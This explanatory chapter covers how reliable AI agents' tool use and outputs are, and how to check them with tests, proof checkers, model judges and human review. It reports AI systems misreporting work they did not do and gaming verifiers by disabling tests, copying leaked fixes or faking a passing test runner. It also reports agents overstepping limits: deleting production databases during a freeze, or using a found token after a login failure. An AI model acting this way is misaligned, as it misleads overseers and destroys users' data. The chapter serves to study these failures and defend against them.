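A model sometimes doesn't use a tool even when its instructions require one. Yang and colleagues told models to use the interpreter for every arithmetic problem, but GPT-OSS-20B received no tool result in 52 of 300 runs in one test. This does not always cause errors. In another test, the model received no result on 23 of 100 problems but answered all 100 correctly.

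Models also write tool calls that fail. In the Thinkingbox tests, about one in six of Claude Opus 5's calls returned an error. The agent can react to an error message, but a wrong value of the right type, such as three lamps instead of two, produces no error.

Some tool calls fail only because of their format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested small models that can fill in tokens in any order instead of from left to right. On one part of a standard test of tool calls, Dream-7B got 63.9% right when it had to write them in JSON, a text format that lists named values, but only 22.4% in Python. According to the paper, the model could often pick the right function but not write the call correctly. Sampling at temperature 1 instead of decoding greedily lowered the JSON score to 22.3%.

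### How constrained decoding works

Developers can prevent format errors with constrained decoding, which excludes any token that would break the required format. For the refund tool, the developer might write a schema (a description of the format) that requires a JSON object with two whole numbers, "order" and "quantity". A correct call would be `{"order": 4471, "quantity": 2}`.

Before the model runs, a program such as Outlines converts the schema into a finite state machine, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains. This is a chart of every position the text can reach and what may follow from there. At the start, only an opening brace may follow, and after "quantity" and its colon, only a number. The software then repeats four steps for each token:

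1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software finds the current position in the chart and sets the probability of every token not allowed there to zero.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token.
4. It moves to the position that this token leads to.

Suppose that after `"quantity": ` the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "two" 0.3 and "3" 0.2. The schema excludes "two", so the software divides the other probabilities by 0.7. This raises the probability of the right value, 2, to 0.71, but it also raises that of the wrong value, 3, to 0.29. Either way, the output will parse, meaning that other software can read it, unless the text reaches its length limit before the closing brace.

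Without the constraint, the shop's software would reject "two" as unreadable. If it asked the model again until the value was readable, the chance of a wrong refund would be the same 29%. But if it passed unreadable requests to staff, the chance would be 20%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that constraints do harm when they "convert visible format failures into valid wrong decisions".

A schema can also restrict the values. If the order contains three lamps, the software can allow only the numbers 1 to 3, which rules out a refund for 30 lamps but still allows a refund for all three.

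### Whether constraints reduce accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that the method cannot make a right answer less likely if that answer fits the schema and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Its new probability is

*P*(answer) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

where *Z*₁ is the total probability of the tokens allowed at the first position of the answer, *Z*₂ the total at the second, and so on. Each *Z* is at most one, so dividing by them can only raise the probability. In the lamp example, the one *Z* that matters is 0.7. The same formula applies to every wrong answer that fits the schema.

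In experiments with 11 open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. One task asked for the last letters of four names. Constraining the answer to exactly four letters raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%. Nguyen and colleagues say the accuracy losses others have reported came mainly from changes in the prompt and output format.

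*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Asking three models for JSON without enforcing it changed their accuracy by −3.4 to +5.7 percentage points. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two assumptions in the proof might explain the conflict. The first is that the model's reasoning stays the same, but it will change if the grammar applies from the first token, because the model cannot work through the problem before it starts the JSON. The second is that a right answer in the wrong format counts as an error. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), none of GPT-4o's answers to one prompt were valid JSON, because the model put formatting marks around them, but 95.7% were correct when read with a more tolerant parser. A constraint would therefore appear to help a lot if the answers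 were scored with the strict parser, and hardly at all with the tolerant one.

Accuracy also varies with the model and the serving program. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that enforcing JSON raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. In *The Constraint Tax*, the accuracy of SmolLM2, a small model, changed with the serving program. Developers therefore have to test the exact combination of model, schema and software they plan to use.

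A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens. Constraining the reasoning itself is riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6%.

### When a tool returns a wrong result

A well-formed call can still bring back a false result, because of a bug in the model's own program, for example, or an error in a database. Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University studied how agents respond. They gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned:

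- For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a wrong answer. One set of results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
- For delegation, the agent had to summarise documents with the help of a sub-agent, a second model that reported on each one. The researchers replaced a main claim in each report with a false one.
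- For the code interpreter, they used the 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

Each model also did every task three times without the tool. The last column of the table covers only the items that a model got right in at least two of those attempts. All figures are averages over the 14 models.

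| Tool | Right without the tool | Repeated the false result | Repeated it on items it had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

An agent has good reason to rely on a search result about who holds an office, since that can change. But models also replaced right answers with false search results about facts that never change. All 14 models first answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing a false result. On a subset of 90 questions, the more capable models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also repeated the false answer in 49% to 59% of the cases where they saw it.

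Even when the researchers changed the interpreter's numbers by a factor of between 2 and 101, models repeated the false result 24.5% of the time. A wrong sign was easier to spot, and with the smaller factors, models repeated 15% of the false numbers with the wrong sign, compared with 56% of those with the right sign. Models also differed greatly. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems by itself but replaced 60% of its right answers with a false result, while Muse-Glimmer-30B replaced fewer than 5%.

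The interpreter test was harder than most real situations. Models had instructions to use the tool, and the factor stayed the same for each problem, so running the same program again gave the same wrong number. Real interpreters very rarely miscalculate, so the test measures how models respond to wrong results, not how often they get them.

Six models repeated 40.2% of the false numbers that came from the interpreter, but only 1.8% of the same numbers when the user stated them in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool, so the source of the number may not be the only cause of the gap.

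Errors from several tools can combine. Six models had to look up a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. They got more than 98% of the tasks right when both tools returned correct results. When both returned false results, they got 26% right if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 20% if a search did.

### Noticing an error without reporting it

Some models repeated a false result even when their reasoning had identified a problem with it. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B repeated a false number from the interpreter, its reasoning mentioned a problem in 96% of cases and contained the right value in 64%, but its answer included a warning in only 7%. Across all models, 4.2% of answers that repeated a false result from search or the interpreter included a warning, and two thirds of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B.

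Yang and colleagues then tried three instructions on six models. One told the model to compare the result with what it already knew, another to run a different check if the two conflicted, and the third to tell the user about any conflict. The table gives the share of false results that the models repeated.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
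| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check again | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare also made models distrust correct results. When the tools worked properly, it lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% with search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with the sub-agent. The instruction to check again caused no such drop, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. But models that followed it still repeated most of the false search results.

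Warning labels helped even less. When the researchers marked search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, the models still repeated 70.3% of the false answers. Without that instruction, the labels had no statistically significant effect.

Training models to prefer answers that didn't rely on false tool results lowered the rate at which they accepted such results by at most 4.7 percentage points. But training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful tool use raised its rate by 12 points, perhaps because every tool in those examples had worked.

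In three models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to distinguish correct from false interpreter results almost perfectly, even in runs where the model had accepted the result. But adjusting the activations to use this signal helped only a little. At the best setting for Qwen3-30B, the model repeated 45% of false results, down from 58%, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 29%. Stronger adjustments made it less accurate even when the interpreter worked.

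### Claims about work that did not happen

A model can also misreport its work when no tool has returned anything false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of this. The first measured how often models' final messages on coding tasks were misleading, for example by claiming that the model had completed an action, checked its work or used a tool when it had not. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages were misleading about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra's.

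OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonest reports and does not expect the same rates in ordinary use. It also left out the standard instructions its products use to prevent such behaviour. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the rates.

The second test gave a model a task that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. OpenAI counted a failure if the final message did not mention this. A model could therefore fail by answering from memory without claiming to have searched, but a user who expected a search would probably assume it had done one.

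GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%, according to a late September appendix to the card. The main part of the card describes the gap as only tenfold. OpenAI slightly updated the test in between, which may explain the discrepancy. Astra failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time when OpenAI gave it a time limit instead of maximum reasoning effort, and more time did not clearly help.

OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks, not selected to provoke dishonesty. An automatic monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's responses and 19.5% of Sol's. Minor misbehaviour includes exaggerated claims of success but also many other faults, such as concealed uncertainty, so the rate of false reports alone must be lower.

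The software that carries out tool calls can log each one, so an operator can check what the model did without relying on its output. If an agent tells a customer that the shop has paid a refund of $44.10, a short program can search the log for a successful payment of that amount. This check can catch a false report of a payment, but not a refund that the agent calculated for the wrong number of lamps and then paid.

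## Checking outputs with tests, proofs and judges

A verifier is anything outside a model's draft that accepts or rejects it, such as software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. A program that searches an agent's log for a payment is a simple example. If the verifier rejects a draft, the model can try again until one passes. How well this loop makes up for an unreliable model depends mostly on how often the verifier accepts wrong drafts.

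### Generate, check, retry

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and ordinary software runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and revises the patch or starts over. The loop stops when a patch passes or the budget runs out.

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is right, *s* the chance that the verifier accepts a right draft, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

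*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table uses a fairly good verifier, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, and assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Chance that a draft is right | Drafts that pass | Passing drafts that are right | Chance that a draft passes within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 51% | 87% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 9% | 68% |

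With the same verifier, a good model's accepted answers are very reliable, but only about half of a poor model's accepted answers are correct. In the third row, raising *s* to 1 would increase that share only from 51% to 53%, while cutting *f* to 0.01 would increase it to 91%.

On a single task, retrying doesn't change the share of passing drafts that are right, because each new draft has the same chances as the last. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending with a right answer is this share (the third column) multiplied by the chance that at least one draft passes. With *p* = 0.1, the chance of ending with a right answer is 9.5% after one attempt and 45% after ten. It can't exceed 51%, because the loop stops at the first draft that passes, and 49% of passing drafts are wrong.

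A verifier can even reduce the number of correct answers if the model can't retry after a rejection. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of its tasks in a single attempt. When a model judged each patch and discarded the doubtful ones, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge also discarded some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

### Why later attempts add more wrong answers

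Most workloads mix easy and hard tasks, which makes retrying less useful than it looks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a simple model of this, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on short programming exercises. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. A draft has an 87% chance of being right on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. The verifier accepts every right draft and a quarter of the wrong ones. The next table applies these values to 1,000 tasks.

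| Attempt | Tasks still open | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

Nearly all the easy tasks leave the loop after one or two attempts, so the later attempts go to the hard ones. If the loop continues until every task has an accepted answer, about 72% of the answers will be right, down from 84% after the first attempt.

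Whether to try again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. If the two are equal, the third attempt makes things worse, even if computing is free. If the harm is four times as large, the loop should stop after the first attempt, and if it is ten times as large, the model isn't worth using for these tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They let models retry short programming exercises from two sets, HumanEval and MBPP, until a program passed the original tests. They then checked the passing programs with much larger sets of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models whose curves they compared. Passing programs from weaker models were also wrong more often. Some weak models could not have matched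 a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

Iyengar repeated part of this analysis with 17 models and got results that are compatible with the earlier ones, although they look like the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass the tests, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 97% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be right and 88% of Vicuna's. The value of *f* therefore depends on both the verifier and the model, and an operator who changes the model has to measure it again.

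These exercises are much simpler than most programming work. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop on 449 problems from real Python projects. New bug reports rarely come with a test, so a model wrote one from each report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed these tests on 229 problems, but 50 of the patches (21.8%) failed the developers' own tests, which the model never saw. On the other 220 problems, the model could revise its work up to 15 times. This produced 22 more patches that passed the model-written tests, but 14 of them were wrong.

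The net gain was five correct patches rather than eight, because one of the eight had already been correct before revision and the revisions broke two other correct patches. GPT-4o's results were similar.

One of the reports was about a web page that displayed `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotation marks. The model's test checked only this example, and the revised patch passed it. But when the patch could not convert data to the required format, it displayed a placeholder, whereas the developers' test required the original text. The model's test was also not an independent check, because the loop could rewrite it instead of the patch. The loop changed the test in 4 of the 22 cases.

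### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

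When *f* is close to zero, nearly every accepted proof is right, even if the model almost always fails. Retrying is then safe, and a model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts can still be useful. Lean has a few known weak points, such as a bug in the kernel or an extra axiom that someone has slipped in. Both are easy to guard against, because an independent kernel can repeat the check and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

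The strongest cases so far are two proofs that OpenAI's models produced in October 2026. One settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Scott Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The other proves the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found this proof on 18 October and there was a Lean version the next day. Anyone can rerun the check on either proof, so accepting the results doesn't require trusting the models.

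Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, however, and that statement may differ from what a mathematician had in mind. For example, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers. Someone who overlooks this can write a theorem about differences that Lean accepts but that does not mean what they intended. A person still has to compare the statement, and any new definitions it uses, with the original question.

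Checking that a statement has been translated correctly into Lean takes much less work than checking its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a collection of AI-generated results. OpenAI's staff helped to formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who wants to check the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The published files described these statements as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun. Someone will probably soon notice a mistranslation of a famous conjecture with standard definitions, but the risk is more serious for an obscure result that few people will read.

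Models also increasingly translate proofs into formal languages. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and formalized its proofs in Lean. But a checked proof can still be hard to learn from. Henry Yuen, who works on one of the subjects in OpenAI's collection, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's paper on the subject explains routine material at length and makes its main idea hard to find. He also finds that the Lean version gives no understanding.

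Proof checkers also work for software, if someone can state exactly what the software should do. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, so the programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This takes one more line for a sorting program, but a full specification for a web shop could be as long as the program and as likely to contain mistakes.

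### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with an expected one, so it cannot catch errors that appear only with other inputs. The best evidence of how much tests miss comes from audits of SWE-bench. This benchmark gives agents bug reports and feature requests from real projects and grades their patches with the original developers' tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

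Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests in two stages. First, GPT-5 wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject any that still passed. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

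In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a program for building websites, passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, though they would fail if the password were stored as a number. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes.

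The 19.8% figure is an estimate of the share of wrong patches, because the added tests may miss some errors and may reject correct patches that differ from the developers' solution. Yu and colleagues found such overly strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them before calculating the result. An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare 33 studies of this kind and warn against combining their figures. One of them, PatchDiff, examined 877 passing patches. Of these, 68 failed when the auditors ran all of the project's own tests, and 260 behaved differently from the developers' patch on at least one input. People inspected 77 of those 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program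 should do in that situation.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI reviewed tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. In a retry loop, an occasional false rejection only leads to another attempt. But if a test rejects every right solution, the loop can end only with a wrong answer or none. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that comes close to this. The program has to report whether a value is missing from a list, but the test passes only if the program reports "false" for a value that is missing.

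That task belongs to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Most often the tests or instructions were unfair to correct solutions, but experienced engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

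*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Weak tests were the main reason in only 34 cases. In one of these, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for reuse, but the tests checked only the error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would pass.

Models can write extra tests with little effort, but their quality varies. SWEPatchTest, another study in Wu and colleagues' comparison, tried model-written tests on large collections of patches for 619 tasks. The best setup produced tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of the tasks. Its tests accepted every correct patch in the collection and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of the tasks.

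Passing a good set of tests is still strong evidence. Even if all the rejections by Yu and colleagues were justified, four out of five passing patches would be right, provided their tests missed nothing. That rate is good enough for a draft that a programmer will read, but not for code that goes straight into a payment system.

### Models as judges

Usually no program can check an essay, a summary or legal advice, so developers often ask another language model to judge the result. A model judge costs little to run and can assess almost anything, but it tends to make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it judges.

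Iyengar analyzed the decisions of eight model judges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, the formula implies that only about 65% of the accepted answers are right. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

More judges did not help, because the judges failed on the same answers. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote among nine judgments accepted 95.5% of the right answers but also 53.4% of the wrong ones, and the accepted answers became slightly less reliable. Extra judgments did help on the GPQA science questions, where fewer of the judges accepted the wrong answers. Using nine judgments instead of one raised the share of those questions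 with a right final answer by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

Judges can also favour one model over another. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which give answers a numerical score instead of a verdict. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them let through more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed. This correction requires a sample of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

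In coding audits, models and people agree on most faults but not all. When OpenAI's agents reported a particular fault in a SWE-Bench Pro task, human reviewers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The agents named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks, less than half the engineers' rate. Dan and colleagues also used models to search for faults, with a person reviewing some of the reports. Engineers then examined the 200 tasks flagged this way and rejected the complaint in 45. A model judge therefore works better for choosing what people should look at than for making the final decision.

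### Human review

People can notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's style standards.

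The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their patches after a review, as a human developer normally would. The reviewers were also inconsistent. When METR gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had adopted, they accepted only 68%. The estimate of "about half" already allows for this inconsistency.

Other studies show that experts disagree. In one that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, five developers to each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. A single reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, although the majority may have been right about the other 71.

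Careful review is also slow. The 23 engineers who examined the 200 flagged tasks for Dan and colleagues needed 404 hours, or about two hours per task. An agent can produce a patch in minutes, so a person who reviews every patch this thoroughly will soon fall behind. A reviewer is also likely to read less closely after fifty good patches in a row, and better agents produce longer runs of good patches.

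Many teams already skip human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 changes by AI agents that larger GitHub projects merged in May and early June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and some developers may have read the code without recording a review. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for changes written by OpenAI's Codex.

### When a model exploits the check

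The formula treats *f* as a fixed number, but it can rise when a model learns which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose a model fixes a bug properly in 10% of its attempts and passes the tests without fixing it in another 2%. Reinforcement learning rewards both equally, so both become more common. If the shortcut is easier to learn, it may become the model's usual method. Test scores will then rise while the programs get no better, or get worse.

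Baker and colleagues, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, reported that a model trained this way on coding tasks learned to disable tests instead of improving the code. Developers also often train reasoning models on stored drafts that have passed a verifier, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that any wrong drafts among them become examples for the model to imitate.

A model can also exploit a weak check without further training. While repairing the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the developers' fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks, so about a third of the successes had depended on finding the answer. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into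 failures and only 15 failures into passes.

With the network blocked, some agents could no longer download a fix, so they altered stored copies of software libraries or supplied a forged version. Neither change appeared in the patch, but both could affect the grade because the tests ran on the system where the agent had worked. To show how serious this weakness was, the researchers wrote a simple program that fixed nothing. It replaced Python, which runs the tests, with a script that printed "PASSED", and it received full marks. Dan and colleagues now copy only the patch to a clean system and run the tests there. Wu and colleagues describe a much older version of the same fault, in which a repair program changed the PHP interpreter and the changed interpreter then helped to judge its own tests.

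Hiding the tests from the model doesn't reliably stop it from writing wrong patches that pass them. When Ahmed and colleagues showed Claude only whether its patch had passed, the number of revised patches that passed fell from 22 to 14, but 8 of the 14 were still wrong. A more reliable precaution is to reserve a second set of tests for the final decision and not use it when writing or choosing the patch. If the model fails this set much more often than the first, it has learned to pass the first set without solving the problem. However, the second set becomes less independent each time someone uses its results to improve the model.

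### Which tasks have a good check

A check is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. In tasks with sound checks that take little time or compute, the right answer is usually precisely defined and much easier to confirm than to find.

| Task | Available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem stated in Lean | The kernel | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
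| Find the factors of a large number | Multiplication | Practically nothing |
| Satisfy a list of logical conditions | Testing each condition | A condition that someone left out or wrote down wrongly |
| Fix a bug | Software tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Write a research proof in ordinary language | Expert readers | A subtle gap |
| Summarise a report | A person or model that compares the two | Omissions and slight changes of meaning |
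| Forecast an election | None until the result is known | – |

In some tasks, only one of the possible answers is easy to check. Anyone can confirm a solution to a list of logical conditions by trying it, but a model that claims no solution exists would need to supply a proof, because a single example cannot confirm that claim.

Lean provides a sound check for proofs written in it, but many proofs in research mathematics haven't been written in Lean yet. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presents attempts by the company's model at ten research problems and notes that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. When a model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the argument.

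For many everyday questions, no check is available when the user needs the answer. A forecast of next year's sales, advice on whether to accept a job, or a diagnosis based on vague symptoms may prove wrong later, but until then a verifier can only judge whether it seems reasonable.

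## The new risks that tool access brings

Checking a draft before anyone relies on it works well as long as the draft is only text. If a chatbot tells a customer that the refund for two lamps is $66.15 instead of $44.10, the shop can send a correction. But if an agent has already paid the $66.15, the shop has to ask the customer to return the difference, and a file can't be recovered once an agent deletes the only copy.

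Tools also expose agents to text written by strangers, such as web pages and emails. Some of that text may contain instructions meant to make the agent use its tools against its user.

### Two deleted databases

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it. He reported that the agent had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code without his permission, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

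The agent then told Lemkin that nothing could undo the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to a blog post by Vanlightly.

PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* summarises the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a login problem during a routine task. It searched local files for another way in and found a token, a kind of password for programs. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the volume also contained the recent backups.

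The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that nobody at PocketOS had realised the token allowed deletions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but The Verge and Railway both report that the data was recovered.

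Some details of the PocketOS case come from an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which may not give the real cause of the deletion. The cases also don't show how often agents cause this kind of damage, since agents that delete nothing rarely make the news. But such cases keep occurring. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server.

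Lemkin's agent had instructions not to make changes, and the PocketOS agent, according to its own explanation, had explicit rules against destructive actions. Both agents were still able to delete the data. An instruction only makes an action less likely, but a system that withholds the necessary permission can block it whatever the model writes.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Engineers had ways to contain faulty programs and careless employees long before AI agents existed. Some of these methods prevent harmful actions, and others only limit the damage.

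| Limit | Does it prevent harmful actions? | Does it reduce the cost of those that occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the permissions a task needs | Yes, outside those permissions | Only by limiting what the agent can reach |
| Dry run: a preview of what a command would do | Only if someone or something checks the preview | No |
| Reversible changes | No | Yes, if someone notices in time |
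| Spending cap | Only payments above the cap | Yes, it limits the total loss |
| Confirmation by the user | Only if the user notices the problem | No |

An agent that issues refunds needs to look up orders and make payments, but not to delete orders. If the developer gives it an account without permission to delete them, the database will reject a deletion request. The model may write such requests as often as before, but they do no harm. This practice, called least privilege, does not prevent mistakes that the permissions allow, such as a refund for three lamps instead of two.

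It also fails if the agent can find a more powerful password, as an agent did at PocketOS. OpenAI tested how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the models. Still, an operator should remove other passwords from the files an agent can read, instead of expecting it to stop at the first refusal.

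A dry run might report that a command would delete one storage volume and all its backups. The agent could read this report and reconsider, but the misunderstanding that produced the command may also lead it to accept the report. A simple program can instead apply a fixed rule, such as stopping any command that would delete more than ten records.

Databases make some changes reversible by grouping them in a transaction. A single command can cancel the whole group until another command commits it, which makes the changes permanent. Backups and delayed deletion allow recovery after that, and Railway added a delay to its deletions after the PocketOS incident. A backup needs separate permissions, though, so that an agent that deletes the data can't also delete the backup. A company also can't reverse everything that happens outside its own systems, such as a stranger reading a leaked document.

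Reducing the cost of an error can be worth more than making it rarer. Suppose an agent deletes a database by mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and losing the data permanently would cost $1 million. The average cost is then $100 per task. Halving the error rate would reduce the average to $50. Keeping a separate backup that limits the loss to a day's work, worth $10,000, would reduce it to $1 without changing the error rate.

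A spending cap works in a similar way. If the shop lets its agent pay out at most $500 a day, a faulty agent can still waste $500 every day until someone notices. The cap also blocks legitimate refunds once the agent reaches it, so a shop with many returns needs a higher cap and must accept a larger possible loss.

### Asking the user first

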